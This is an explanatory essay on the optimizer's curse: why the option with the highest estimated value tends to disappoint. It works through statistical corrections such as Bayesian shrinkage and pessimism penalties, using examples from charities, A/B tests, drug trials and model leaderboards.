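# Correcting for the optimizer's curse or being deliberately pessimistic when choosing the action a proxy ranks highest

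## Why the best-looking action disappoints

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the option with the highest estimated value to be worth less than its estimate. It arises when someone scores several options with some error and picks the one with the highest score. It affects firms choosing among investment projects, charity evaluators comparing programmes, and developers who have a language model write many answers and keep the one that a second model scores highest. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and attributed it to selection. Even when the estimates are unbiased, the chosen option will be worth less than its estimate on average.

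There are two main responses. One pulls each estimate toward what a well-informed person would have expected before seeing it, which removes the bias if that expectation was right. The other allows for the expectation being wrong by ranking the options on deliberately low estimates of their value. Choosing between these responses requires separating two problems, because picking the option with the highest estimate can both overstate that option's value and lead to choosing a worse option.

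The "winner's curse" in auctions is an older, related idea. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* traces it to three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, who argued in 1971 that oil companies were earning unexpectedly little on offshore leases. The winner of an auction tends to be the company that most overvalued the tract. Harrison and March wrote in 1984 about "postdecision surprise", the gap between what a decision maker expected and what happened, and Smith and Winkler built on their term.

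### The model

A decision maker has n possible actions. Action i has a true value μ_i, which nobody observes, and a proxy estimate V_i, which is the true value plus an error:

V_i = μ_i + error_i

Smith and Winkler use "true value" to mean the expected value that an analyst would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. A $50,000 consulting study, for example, might substitute for an analysis that would cost millions. The eventual outcome can still differ from the true value because of luck, but these differences average out over many decisions.

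Suppose the estimates are unbiased, meaning that each error averages zero whatever the true values are. The decision maker takes the action with the highest estimate, V_i. Disappointment is that estimate minus the action's true value.

Disappointment averages zero for each estimate taken alone, but not for the action chosen because its estimate is highest. An action can rank first because it is good or because its estimate has a large positive error, and usually both contribute. The errors of top-ranked actions are therefore not a representative sample of all errors. Unbiasedness means that errors average zero before anyone sees the estimates, which no longer has to hold once the decision maker has used those estimates to choose.

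*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a proof that needs only two comparisons. Let w be the action the proxy ranks highest and b the action that is truly best.

- Since b is worth at least as much as w, the disappointment V_w − μ_w is at least V_w − μ_b.
- Since w has the highest estimate, V_w − μ_b is at least V_b − μ_b.

The last quantity averages zero because b's estimate is unbiased, like all the others, and only the true values determine which action is b. Average disappointment therefore cannot be negative, and it is positive if there is any chance that another action outscores b. The argument does not require the errors to be normal or independent.

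The estimate doesn't have to come from a formal calculation either. The Tuck School of Business's *Curb Your Enthusiasm* describes an experiment in which people looked at listing sheets from recent home sales, picked the house they thought had sold for the most, and then guessed its price. They overestimated significantly, compared with guesses about single houses that the researchers had assigned at random.

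### How large the disappointment is

In the simplest case, all n actions are equally good. Their estimates then differ only through their errors, and the disappointment is the largest of the n errors. If the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the disappointment averages σ × M_n, where M_n is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Smith and Winkler's first example has three actions, each worth exactly zero, with errors of standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, which is entirely error.

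M_n can be calculated by numerical integration, though it has no simple closed formula. The chance that all n draws fall below a level v is the chance that one draw does, raised to the power n. This gives the distribution of the largest draw, and M_n is the average of that distribution. Gwern Branwen's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates exact values for n up to 200 and compares approximations for larger n. The table compares M_n with the usual rule of thumb, √(2 ln n).

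| Number of actions n | M_n | √(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

The rule of thumb is an upper bound, and *Asymptotic Estimation of the Maximum of n Normal Random Variables* (Su, 2025) gives a short proof. For any positive t, exp(t × M_n) is at most the average of exp(t × the largest draw), because the exponential function curves upward. The largest of n positive terms is at most their sum, and the sum averages n × exp(t²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives M_n ≤ (ln n)/t + t/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln n), where it equals √(2 ln n).

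The ratio of M_n to the bound approaches 1, but slowly. For 4,096 draws, Su's simulation gives 3.63 against a bound of 4.08, and at a million draws the bound is still 8% too high. The bound is useful for seeing how M_n grows, but it is a poor way to set an actual correction. If errors are normally distributed, going from a thousand candidates to a million raises the winner's expected error by only half. It can grow much faster if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common.

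Equal true values are also the worst case for disappointment. Smith and Winkler's next example keeps three actions and errors of standard deviation 1 but sets the true values at −Δ, 0 and Δ. The wider the spacing, the more often the truly best action ranks highest, and if it always did, selection would not inflate its estimate. The 2006 paper gave an expected disappointment of 0.22 for a spacing of 1.0, but *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports an error in the simulation and corrects the figure to 0.54. At a spacing of 2.0, the correct figure is 0.21, not 0.05, so disappointment falls with spacing much more slowly than the original paper suggests. Ben-Haim's 2019 notes still reproduce the uncorrected figures.

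Shared errors reduce disappointment as well. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for developing one oil field, all based on the same estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good, so the error doesn't favor one plan over another. They also consider a simple case with two equally good actions, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and an action with an overestimated value is then chosen. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the chosen action's estimate is too high only 50% of the time and is right on average. Errors that tend to go in opposite directions cause more disappointment than independent ones.

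In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software-engineering tasks. It listed 173 models at the time, with two tied for the lead at 79.2%. By repeatedly redrawing the tasks and re-ranking the models, they estimated that selection had inflated the leading score by 0.9 percentage points. A score of that size on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so if 173 equally able models had independent errors, the winner's score would be nearly 5 points too high. The estimated inflation is less than a fifth of that because the models differ in ability and all face the same tasks, so an easy draw of tasks raises their scores together. Even so, 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than the estimated inflation.

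### Disappointment is not regret

Suppose a charity evaluator compares two programmes, in an example from titotal (2026), in *The best cause will disappoint you*. Programme A would save 350 lives and programme B would save 400. The evaluator overestimates A by 100 and B by 10, so A scores 450 against B's 410, and A gets the money. Three different numbers describe what went wrong:

- The estimate for A exceeds A's own true value by 100. This is the disappointment.
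- The estimate for A exceeds the true value of the best programme, B, by 50.
- The evaluator saves 50 fewer lives than the best choice would have saved. This is the regret.

The numbers fit together, and always do:

(V_w − μ_w) − (V_w − μ_b) = μ_b − μ_w

Disappointment minus the amount by which the winner's estimate exceeds the best true value equals regret. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) state this identity for A/B tests in *Valuing Winners*, where they call disappointment the selective winner's curse and the excess the global winner's curse. Usage varies between authors, and Ben-Haim uses "regret" for what most of this literature calls disappointment.

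Disappointment is regret plus the amount by which the highest estimate exceeds the best true value. With unbiased estimates, both parts are non-negative on average. Regret is never negative, and the highest estimate averages at least as much as the best true value because the average of a maximum is never below the maximum of the averages. Expected regret therefore never exceeds expected disappointment, and it can be much smaller.

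Smith and Winkler's spaced example shows how differently disappointment and regret behave. With true values of −1, 0 and 1, the highest estimate averages 1.22, which is 0.22 above the best true value. This excess was mistakenly printed in 2006 as the disappointment. The misprint is useful because subtracting the old column from the corrected one gives the expected regret.

| Spacing Δ | Disappointment (corrected) | Winner's estimate minus best true value (printed in 2006) | Regret |
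|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

Regret is zero where disappointment is greatest, because all three actions are equally good there and no choice among them can be a mistake. Regret peaks at a spacing of around 0.8, where the actions differ enough for a wrong choice to matter but not enough for the estimates to distinguish them reliably. At a spacing of 1.0, the estimates rank the best action first 73% of the time.

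A large disappointment is not evidence of a bad decision. Gelman (2026) makes the same point about decision trees in the blog post *The optimizer's curse*: the person optimizing may be choosing as well as the information allows, and the fault is in the naive estimate of what the choice is worth. Someone who only has to pick an action can ignore the disappointment, but it matters to anyone who has to promise a result, set a budget or decide whether the winner is worth its price.

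### When a correction changes the choice

Both responses to the curse replace the raw estimates with other numbers, but quite often the same action still ranks highest.

The first response needs a prior, a probability distribution for the true values before anyone sees the estimates. It might describe how much programmes of a certain kind usually achieve. Combining the prior with an estimate gives a posterior mean, the expected true value given both. Shrinkage replaces the estimate with the posterior mean, which usually lies between the estimate and the prior's average. *Shrink Responsibly* (Hull and Kolesár, 2026) describes the practice for measuring how much schools and teachers raise test scores. An extreme estimate with a large standard error moves far toward the average, since it probably reflects noise, while a precise estimate hardly moves.

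A pessimistic rule ranks actions by a value deliberately set below their expected value, or limits how far the choice may follow the proxy. A common version subtracts λ standard errors from each estimate, where λ is a pessimism coefficient that the decision maker sets.

Suppose that every error has the same standard deviation σ and that the same prior, with mean m, applies to every action. In the standard case where shrinkage is linear, it turns each estimate into m + k(V_i − m), with a single shrinkage factor k between 0 and 1, which moves the estimates closer together. The penalty turns each estimate into V_i − λσ, which lowers them all by the same amount. Neither changes the order of the estimates, so the same action is chosen and regret stays the same, although disappointment changes, perhaps a great deal.

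Penalizing uncertain estimates can change which action ranks first when their errors differ in size. A commenter on Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) made up an example with ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. One label is exact and reads 50. The other nine are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest of them reads 60. All nine of those boxes hold 45 coins, so a person who trusts the labels picks the box marked 60, gets 15 fewer coins than expected, and ends up with five fewer than the exact box holds. The noise has a standard deviation of about 8.2. A penalty of one standard deviation lowers the 60 to just under 52, which still ranks first, but a penalty of 1.5 standard deviations puts the exact box first.

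titotal simulated the same problem on a larger scale. Thirty charitable programmes have true effects drawn from one distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 100 lives. Fifteen are "grounded", with errors of standard deviation 50, and fifteen are "speculative", with errors of 200. The raw ranking puts a speculative programme first 93% of the time, although on average the best-scoring grounded programme saves nearly twice as many lives as the best-scoring speculative one. Shrinkage keeps 0.8 of a grounded estimate and 0.2 of a speculative one, and after it a grounded programme comes first 90% of the time. Within each group the order stays exactly as it was.

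The two responses can disagree, and subtracting a penalty for uncertainty can be less cautious than using an ordinary expected value. Suppose a grounded programme has an estimate of 100 lives and a speculative one has an estimate of 300. Shrinkage gives expected values of 80 and 60, which favours the grounded programme. Subtracting one standard error gives 50 and 100, which favours the speculative one. The penalty favours the grounded programme only when λ, the number of standard errors subtracted, exceeds about 1.33.

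Correction can also change the choice when the errors are equal in size, if a default of known value is available, such as an established treatment or keeping the money. Suppose the default is worth 1.0, the best of ten new candidates scores 1.5 with a standard error of 1, the prior mean is 0 and the shrinkage factor k is 0.5. Shrinkage lowers the candidate's score to 0.75, and a penalty of one standard error lowers it to 0.5. Either correction leaves the candidate ahead of the other nine but below the default, so the default becomes the better choice.

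The optimizer's curse can arise with just one candidate when the alternative is a default. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a single proposed change that is truly worse than the current version by an amount e, measured with normal error of standard deviation e. About 16% of the time, the change measures better than the current version, so a rule that adopts any measured improvement will adopt it. In those cases the error averages 1.53e, so the change looks like a gain of about half of e when it is really a loss of e. Shrinking the measured gain toward zero would not prevent this, because the gain would still be positive. Preventing it requires either a prior under which a typical proposal does harm or a rule that adopts a change only if its measured gain exceeds a set margin.

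## Correcting the estimates by shrinking them toward a prior

Smith and Winkler proposed shrinkage as the remedy for the curse in the same 2006 paper that named it. Andrew Gelman, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu, working independently, published a similar treatment of decision trees a year later. The procedure has four steps:

1. State a prior for the true values. In the simplest case this is an average m and a variance τ², which measures how much actions of this kind really differ.
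2. State the error variance σ_i² of each estimate, which is the square of its standard error.
3. Use Bayes' rule to compute the posterior mean of each action.
4. Choose the action with the highest posterior mean, and use that figure as the forecast of what the action is worth.

Suppose a company has tested three changes to its website. Earlier changes raised sales by 1% on average, and their true effects had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

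| Change | Measured gain | Standard error | Shrinkage factor k | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 4 | 0.2 | 2.0% |
| B | 4% | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5% |
| C | 3% | 1 | 0.8 | 2.6% |

The order reverses. Change A has the highest measured gain, but its test was so noisy that the company should expect a gain of only 2%. The company should launch C and budget for a gain of 2.6%.

### The shrinkage factor

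The factors in the table come from the case where both the prior and the errors are normal. The true value μ has prior mean m and variance τ², and the estimate V varies around μ with variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of μ is proportional to the prior density times the density of the estimate:

exp(−(μ − m)²/2τ²) × exp(−(V − μ)²/2σ²)

The exponent is quadratic in μ, so the posterior is normal too, and its mean lies at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives

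(μ − m)/τ² = (V − μ)/σ²

Solving for μ gives the posterior mean of action i:

m + k_i(V_i − m), where k_i = τ²/(τ² + σ_i²)

The scores have a total variance of τ² + σ_i², so k_i is the share of that variance that comes from real differences between actions. If real differences and errors are equally large, k_i is 0.5. The formula gives the factors of 0.8 and 0.2 in titotal's charity simulation.

The posterior variance, k_i × σ_i², measures the remaining uncertainty. The test reduces the standard deviation from 2 points to only 1.8 for change A, but to 0.9 for change C.

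With other distributions the four steps stay the same, but the posterior mean may not be a straight-line function of the score, so the fraction kept can differ between a moderate score and an extreme one.

### Why disappointment averages zero

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof that posterior means remove the curse. Let P_i be the posterior mean of action i, and let s be the action the decision maker selects. The selection rule can be anything that depends only on the scores. For any given set of scores, s is then one particular action and P_s is one particular number, so

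average of (μ_s − P_s), given the scores = (average of μ_s, given the scores) − P_s = P_s − P_s = 0

The middle step uses only the definition of a posterior mean. The average is zero for every possible set of scores, so it is zero overall.

The proof works for any number of actions and doesn't require normal distributions or independent errors. The decision maker doesn't even have to choose the action with the highest posterior mean. Someone who always took the action with the second-highest mean would make worse choices but would still forecast their value correctly on average.

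A similar argument shows that choosing the action with the highest posterior mean gives the best average result. Let s be that action and j the action chosen by any other rule that uses the same scores. The average of μ_s − μ_j equals the average of P_s − P_j, which cannot be negative because P_s is the highest posterior mean. Choosing s also gives the lowest expected regret, because the best available true value doesn't depend on the rule.

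A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that shrinkage only produces new estimates, so picking the highest of those should bring the same problem back. It doesn't, because a posterior mean is the average true value given the scores. The decision maker already knows those scores, so using them to choose doesn't bias the posterior mean. Choosing this way can bias a raw estimate, which is right on average only for a fixed true value that the decision maker doesn't know.

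For fixed true values, the posterior means are biased, not the raw estimates. If k is 0.2 and the prior mean is 0, an action truly worth 3 will get a posterior mean of 0.6 on average, and one worth −3 will get −0.6. Shrinkage therefore underestimates exceptionally good actions and overestimates exceptionally bad ones. But among all actions with a posterior mean of 0.6, the true values average 0.6, which is the property a forecast should have.

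The proof shows that the posterior means cause no disappointment on average, even when τ² is so large that k is almost 1 and they are almost the same as the raw estimates. The raw estimates do cause disappointment, but only a little, because errors seldom decide which action ranks first when true values really are that widely spread.

The normal case shows how quickly this happens. With n actions and equal error variances, the highest score exceeds the prior mean by M_n × √(τ² + σ²) on average, where M_n is again the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. A share σ²/(τ² + σ²) of that excess is error, so the expected disappointment from using raw scores is

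M_n × σ²/√(τ² + σ²)

For ten actions with errors of standard deviation 1, the expected disappointment is 1.54 if the actions are all equally good, 1.09 if τ, the standard deviation of their true values, is 1, and 0.15 if τ is 10. Someone who assumes a τ of 10 when the actions are in fact nearly equal will barely shrink the scores and will suffer almost the full disappointment. The proof averages true values over the same prior that the decision maker used, so it doesn't guarantee anything if that prior is wrong.

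### Whether it matters that the action won

The shrinkage formula has no term for the number of candidates or for whether an action ranked first. The statistician Philip Dawid drew attention to this in 1994. Suppose a trial compares several crop varieties and a researcher wants to estimate the yield of the one that did best. In classical statistics, where methods are judged by their performance over many repetitions, the researcher must adjust for the selection. In Bayesian statistics, the posterior is the same whether the researcher picked the variety in advance or because it did best in the trial.

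Anyone who has all the scores can already see which variety came first, so learning that variety 7 won adds nothing to a calculation that includes every score.

This is hard to accept because, as *Bayesian Selective Inference* (Rasines and Young, 2020) explains, a Bayesian analysis with a vague prior often gives the same answer as an unadjusted classical analysis, which statisticians agree is wrong after selection. Dawid blamed the vague prior. A very wide prior amounts to a confident belief that the true value is probably far from zero, and if that were so, selection would do little harm.

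A simulation in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (Yekutieli, 2018) shows the difference. It generated 100,000 true effects, most of them close to zero, and measured each with an error of standard deviation 1. A standard test for unusually large results picked out 932 of them. With the correct prior and no adjustment for selection, intervals that should contain the true effect 95% of the time did so for 95.3% of these 932. With a flat prior, they contained 95.1% of all 100,000 true effects but only 65.4% of the 932.

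Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, tested the shrinkage factor by simulation. Each run drew true values for ten actions from a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, then added errors with variance 4 to produce their scores. Senn kept one action at random in 500 runs and the highest-scoring action in another 500, then fitted a line in each group to predict true value from score. The slope was 0.19 for the random actions and 0.20 for the winners, close to the 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 that the formula gives for both. The winners had higher scores, but a given score predicted about the same true value in both groups.

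In the same setup, the scores have variance 5, so the highest-scoring of n actions has an average score of M_n × √5 and an average true value one fifth of that. Both averages rise as n grows.

| Number of actions | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value | Average deduction | Best true value available, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 | 1.54 |
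| 100 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 5.80 | 3.24 |

Going from 10 to 1,000 actions raises the top-scoring action's average score from about 3.4 to 7.2 and its average true value from about 0.7 to 1.4. The shrinkage factor stays at 0.2, but the deduction more than doubles because it is four fifths of a larger score. A decision maker who knows the prior and the error variance doesn't need an extra deduction for considering more actions.

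Regret also grows, from about 0.85 with ten actions to 1.79 with a thousand. Since every error has the same variance, shrinkage doesn't change which action ranks first, and no other way of choosing an action from these scores could lower the average regret.

In a later blog post, *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, Senn explained why the other scores have no effect. Someone who can state the full prior knows as much as if they had already seen the true values of thousands of similar treatments, so the scores of nine more treatments add almost nothing. Few decision makers know that much, and the number of candidates can matter when they know less.

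### When the number of candidates matters

Senn's 2008 paper then considers a class of drug compounds that chemists have derived from the same starting molecule. Some classes work better than others. The true mean of the class, φ, is unknown and has prior mean 0 and variance 1 − γ². The compounds' true values vary around φ with variance γ², so compounds in the same class are very similar when γ² is small.

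For any single compound, the prior mean is still 0 and the total variance is still 1. Suppose the error variance σ² is 1/2 and the compound scores 3. If it is the only one tested, the shrinkage factor is 1/(1 + 1/2), or two thirds, and the posterior mean is 2.

Now suppose that 3 is the top score among ten compounds and the other nine average 1. If γ² is 0.25, the calculation goes as follows:

- The average of the nine other scores varies around φ with variance (0.25 + 0.5)/9, or about 0.083. The prior variance of φ is 0.75, so the shrinkage factor for the class mean is 0.9, and its estimate is 0.9.
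- The remaining variance of φ is 0.075. Adding the variance of 0.25 within the class gives a new prior for the top compound, with mean 0.9 and variance 0.325.
- The shrinkage factor for the top score is 0.325/(0.325 + 0.5), or about 0.39. The posterior mean is 0.9 + 0.39 × (3 − 0.9), or about 1.73.

The next table applies Senn's formula to other class sizes, keeping the top score at 3 and the average of the others at 1.

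| Compounds tested | γ² = 0 | γ² = 0.25 | γ² = 0.5 | γ² = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.89 | 2.00 | 2.03 |
| 10 | 1.14 | 1.73 | 2.00 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 2.19 |

If all compounds in a class are identical (γ² = 0), the top score is mostly luck, and testing more compounds brings the estimate down toward the class average. If the compounds differ a lot, testing more of them raises the estimate. The other scores average 1, which suggests the class is good, and this outweighs the smaller shrinkage factor. At γ² = 0.5 the two effects cancel.

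The number of candidates matters here because their scores are evidence about the class, and that evidence can raise or lower the estimate. The calculation would be the same for any compound that scored 3 while the others averaged 1, whether or not it ranked first. Dawid's result still holds once the analysis includes every score.

Shrinking by the simple factor can fail for someone who knows only the winner's score. *Demystifying the bias from selective inference* (Lu and Deng, 2016) derives the correct posterior mean for a person who knows that an action scored highest but doesn't use the other scores. In one example, ten actions belong to a class with γ² = 0.5 and an error variance of 4, and the winner scores 3.25. Applying the simple factor of 0.2 gives 0.65. The correct figure is 0.40, because a winning score of only 3.25 means the other nine all scored lower, which suggests a weaker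 class.

Lu and Deng show that the simple factor can also shrink the winner's score too much, which happens when the errors are more strongly correlated than the true values. For example, if one faulty instrument measured every action, low scores for the other actions suggest that the instrument wasn't reading high, so the winner's score deserves more trust. In their examples, the discrepancy in either direction grows as the number of actions rises from three to ten. Readers of a report that gives only the winning result should therefore ask for the losing results too.

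### One action tested many times

All of this assumes that each score belongs to a different action. Senn's blog post describes a superficially similar case in which every score belongs to the same treatment. A researcher takes 200 measurements of that treatment, splits them at random into ten samples of 20, and reports the sample with the highest average.

The ordinary formula fails here because it assumes an error that averages zero, and the error in the highest of ten measurements averages more than that. Suppose the prior variance is 1 and each sample average has an error variance of 4, as in Senn's simulation. The highest of the ten averages exceeds the treatment's true value by about 3.1. The formula multiplies that highest average by 0.2, so its forecast is about 0.6 on average, but the treatment's true value averages 0 because nobody chose the treatment over anything else.

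Yekutieli generalized this contrast, building on work by Mandel and Rinott. In the example, students' true ability has mean 0 and variance 1, and they take a test with an error variance of 1. A college admits those who score above 0.

- A professor at the college wants to estimate the ability of an admitted student who scored 1. Each student took the test once, and selection removed some students along with their scores. The ordinary posterior mean is correct, and it is 0.5.
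- Now suppose that every student retakes the test until they score above 0, and the school keeps only that score. Selection removes scores but no students. The expected ability of a student with a recorded score of 1 is then only about 0.1, because weak students have stayed in the group until they had a lucky day.

Yekutieli calls ability a "random" parameter in the professor's case and a "fixed" one in the retake case. To correct for the retakes, Yekutieli divides the ordinary posterior density at each possible ability by the chance that a student of that ability passes, then rescales the result. This gives more weight to low abilities, because students with low ability rarely pass.

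The classification is harder in real decisions. Yekutieli argues that in Senn's drug example the compounds' true effects are more likely to be "fixed", since each compound is a particular substance whose effect doesn't change. For two independent compounds with scores of 0 and 2 and an error variance of 4, treating the effects as fixed lowers the higher-scoring compound's posterior mean from 0.4 to 0.16. Rasines and Young doubt that anyone can always tell which case applies, and they recommend the adjusted posterior as a safeguard.

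The adjustment is too severe for someone who runs one comparison and takes whichever compound wins. The zero-disappointment proof applies to that person, and the right forecast is 0.4. A forecast of 0.16 is right for someone who keeps rerunning the trial of the same two compounds until the second one wins. The right forecast depends on whether the decision maker responds to a poor score by moving on to another action or by measuring the same one again.

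Keeping every measurement avoids the problem. In Senn's case, the average of all ten samples has an error variance of 0.4, so the shrinkage factor is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. The ordinary formula works again, and it shrinks the estimate much less because the average is much more precise.

### Estimating the prior from data

Ben-Haim questions where the Bayesian remedy gets its probability distributions. Sometimes they come from expert judgment, but often the decision maker can estimate them from earlier decisions or from the current candidates, an approach statisticians call empirical Bayes.

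The calculation rests on the fact that the variance of the scores is the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors. The decision maker usually knows the error variance from the size of each test, and can subtract it:

estimated τ² = variance of the scores − average error variance

The average score serves as the prior mean. The variance of the true values is estimated by subtracting the variance of the errors from the variance of the scores, and is usually set to zero if the result is negative. In Senn's simulation, the scores have a variance of about 5 and the errors have a variance of 4, which leaves 1 for the true values and gives the correct shrinkage factor of 0.2.

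A record of past decisions can supply the same figures, provided it includes the actions that scored badly, because a record of only the successes would make the average too high.

If there are two independent estimates of each action's value, the decision maker doesn't need to know the error variance. Because the errors are independent, the covariance between the two estimates across the actions is an estimate of τ². The decision maker can also use the two estimates to make a forecast without a prior. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that choosing an action on one estimate and forecasting its value from the other gives zero disappointment on average, although the choice then uses only part of the information.

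A prior estimated from only a few candidates is unreliable. With ten candidates in Senn's setup, the measured variance of the scores has a standard error of about 2.4 around its true value of 5. If the measured variance is one standard error too high, the estimated shrinkage factor is 0.46 instead of 0.2. In about 38% of cases, the measured variance is below 4, so the estimated τ² is zero and every action gets the same forecast. With a thousand candidates, the estimated factor usually falls between 0.16 and 0.23. An ordinary A/B test has only two treatments, and the single difference between them provides almost no information about τ².

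Even with plenty of data, the shape of the prior is harder to establish than its mean and variance. Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, points out that a person who assumes a normal prior is claiming to know things that might take hundreds or thousands of true drug effects to establish. In the later blog post, Senn drew samples from a known normal distribution and found that samples of 10 and 100 reproduced it badly, and a sample of 1,000 only fairly well. Those samples contained true values, whereas a real record contains estimates with errors.

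Hierarchical Bayes deals with part of this problem. The analyst puts a prior on the prior mean and variance and averages over the values that fit the scores, instead of settling on one estimate of each. Smith and Winkler suggested a version that shrinks the scores toward a weighted average of the analyst's original expectation and the current candidates' scores. Senn's calculation for the ten compounds did the same, giving 90% of the weight to the other nine scores and 10% to the original expectation of 0. The weight on the candidates' scores increases with the number of candidates.

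Companies that run many experiments have enough past results to shrink their estimates routinely. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Meta that estimates the prior from data and adjusts the shrinkage to each experiment's characteristics. This makes the method less sensitive to errors in the prior.

However, the current candidates cannot provide all the figures needed. A set of compounds from one class shows how much its members differ, but not how much classes differ from one another, and Senn notes that this second figure has to come entirely from the prior. It hardly matters with a hundred compounds, whose scores determine the class mean quite precisely, but it can matter a great deal with two or three, and the analyst then has to get it from other classes or rely on judgment.

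## Where a wrong prior leaves the correction short

If the true values vary less than the prior implies, the shrinkage factor k is too close to 1 and some disappointment remains. In the normal case, the highest of n scores exceeds the prior mean by M_n × √(τ² + σ²) on average. The forecast keeps a fraction k_used of that excess, but only a fraction k_true of it is real, so on average

remaining disappointment = (k_used − k_true) × √(τ² + σ²) × M_n

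In Senn's simulation, where τ² is 1 and σ² is 4, the correct factor is 0.2. A decision maker who thinks the true values have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1 will use 0.5.

| Number of actions | Winner's average score | Forecast with k = 0.5 | Average true value | Remaining disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.44 | 1.72 | 0.69 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 5.61 | 2.80 | 1.12 | 1.68 |
| 1,000 | 7.25 | 3.62 | 1.45 | 2.17 |
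| 1,000,000 | 10.88 | 5.44 | 2.18 | 3.26 |

Even the wrong factor removes five eighths of the disappointment that raw scores would cause, whatever n is. But the remaining disappointment grows in proportion to M_n, so it is about twice as large with a thousand candidates as with ten.

By contrast, setting the prior mean too high by d raises the forecast by (1 − k_used) × d, regardless of n. With the correct factor of 0.2, a prior mean that is 1 too high adds 0.8 to the forecast, whether there are ten candidates or a thousand.

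Shrinking too much instead makes the forecast too low. With a factor of 0.1, the best-scoring of a thousand actions turns out 0.72 better than forecast on average. The low forecast may lead the decision maker to reject that action for a default that is worth less.

Estimating the prior from the scores helps only if the decision maker has the right error variance. The scores in this example have a variance of 5. Someone who thinks the errors have a standard deviation of 1.6 instead of 2 will subtract about 2.5 instead of 4, attribute the remaining 2.5 to real differences between actions, and get a factor of about 0.5. More candidates would make the estimate of the scores' variance more precise, but the factor would stay at about 0.5.

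*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* argues that priors are usually too wide, because people use a wide prior to express ignorance. Suppose a gambler wants the coin most likely to land heads, and knows from long experience that one coin does so 65% of the time. There are also some new coins, all fair, but the gambler doesn't know they are fair and treats every frequency of heads between 0 and 100% as equally likely. The gambler flips each new coin three times. Under that prior, a coin that lands heads all three times has a posterior mean of 80%, which is higher than the known coin's 65%.

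A fair coin lands heads three times in a row one time in eight, so with one new coin, the gambler abandons the better coin 12.5% of the time. With ten new coins this happens 74% of the time, and with thirty, 98%. The gambler applies Bayes' rule correctly and still ends up with a 50% coin instead of a 65% one. A hierarchical prior would help, because the results for thirty coins vary about as much as they would by luck alone, which is evidence that the coins are alike.

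A wrong prior can also change the ranking when the estimates' errors differ in size. In titotal's charity example, true effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives, and estimates of 100 for a grounded programme and 300 for a speculative one shrink to 80 and 60. An evaluator who thought the standard deviation was 200 would get 94 and 150 instead, fund the speculative programme, and save 20 fewer lives on average.

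If every posterior mean is within ε of the correct figure, the evaluator may overrate the chosen action by up to ε and underrate the best one by up to ε, so the choice gives up at most 2ε in expected value. *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty via Approximate Posteriors* (Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) derives bounds on regret for a related case, in which an analyst reports an approximate posterior and the audience treats it as exact. Such bounds are of little use if the posterior means are accurate for ordinary scores but badly wrong for extreme ones, because a wide search picks out the extreme scores.

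### Rare large errors

Suppose that true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and that 99% of measurements have an error variance of 1. The other 1% have an error variance of 100, perhaps because a sensor failed or somebody misplaced a decimal point. The decision maker knows these percentages but can't tell which measurements are faulty.

For an ordinary measurement the shrinkage factor is 1/2, and for a faulty one it is 1/101. The correct posterior mean is a weighted average of the two results, and the weights depend on the score. For a score of 5, the calculation goes as follows:

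- Ordinary scores have a variance of 2, which gives a density of 0.00054 at 5. Multiplying by 99% leaves it at about 0.00054.
- Faulty scores have a variance of 101, which gives a density of 0.035 at 5. Multiplying by 1% gives 0.00035.
- The chance that the measurement is faulty is therefore 0.00035/(0.00054 + 0.00035), or 39%.
- The posterior mean is 0.61 × 2.5 + 0.39 × 0.05, or about 1.5.

The last column of the next table comes from an analyst who assumes normal errors and has correctly measured their overall variance as 1.99. This analyst multiplies every score by about a third.

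| Score | Chance that the measurement is faulty | Correct posterior mean | Forecast assuming normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.3% | 1.48 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 6.7% | 1.87 | 1.34 |
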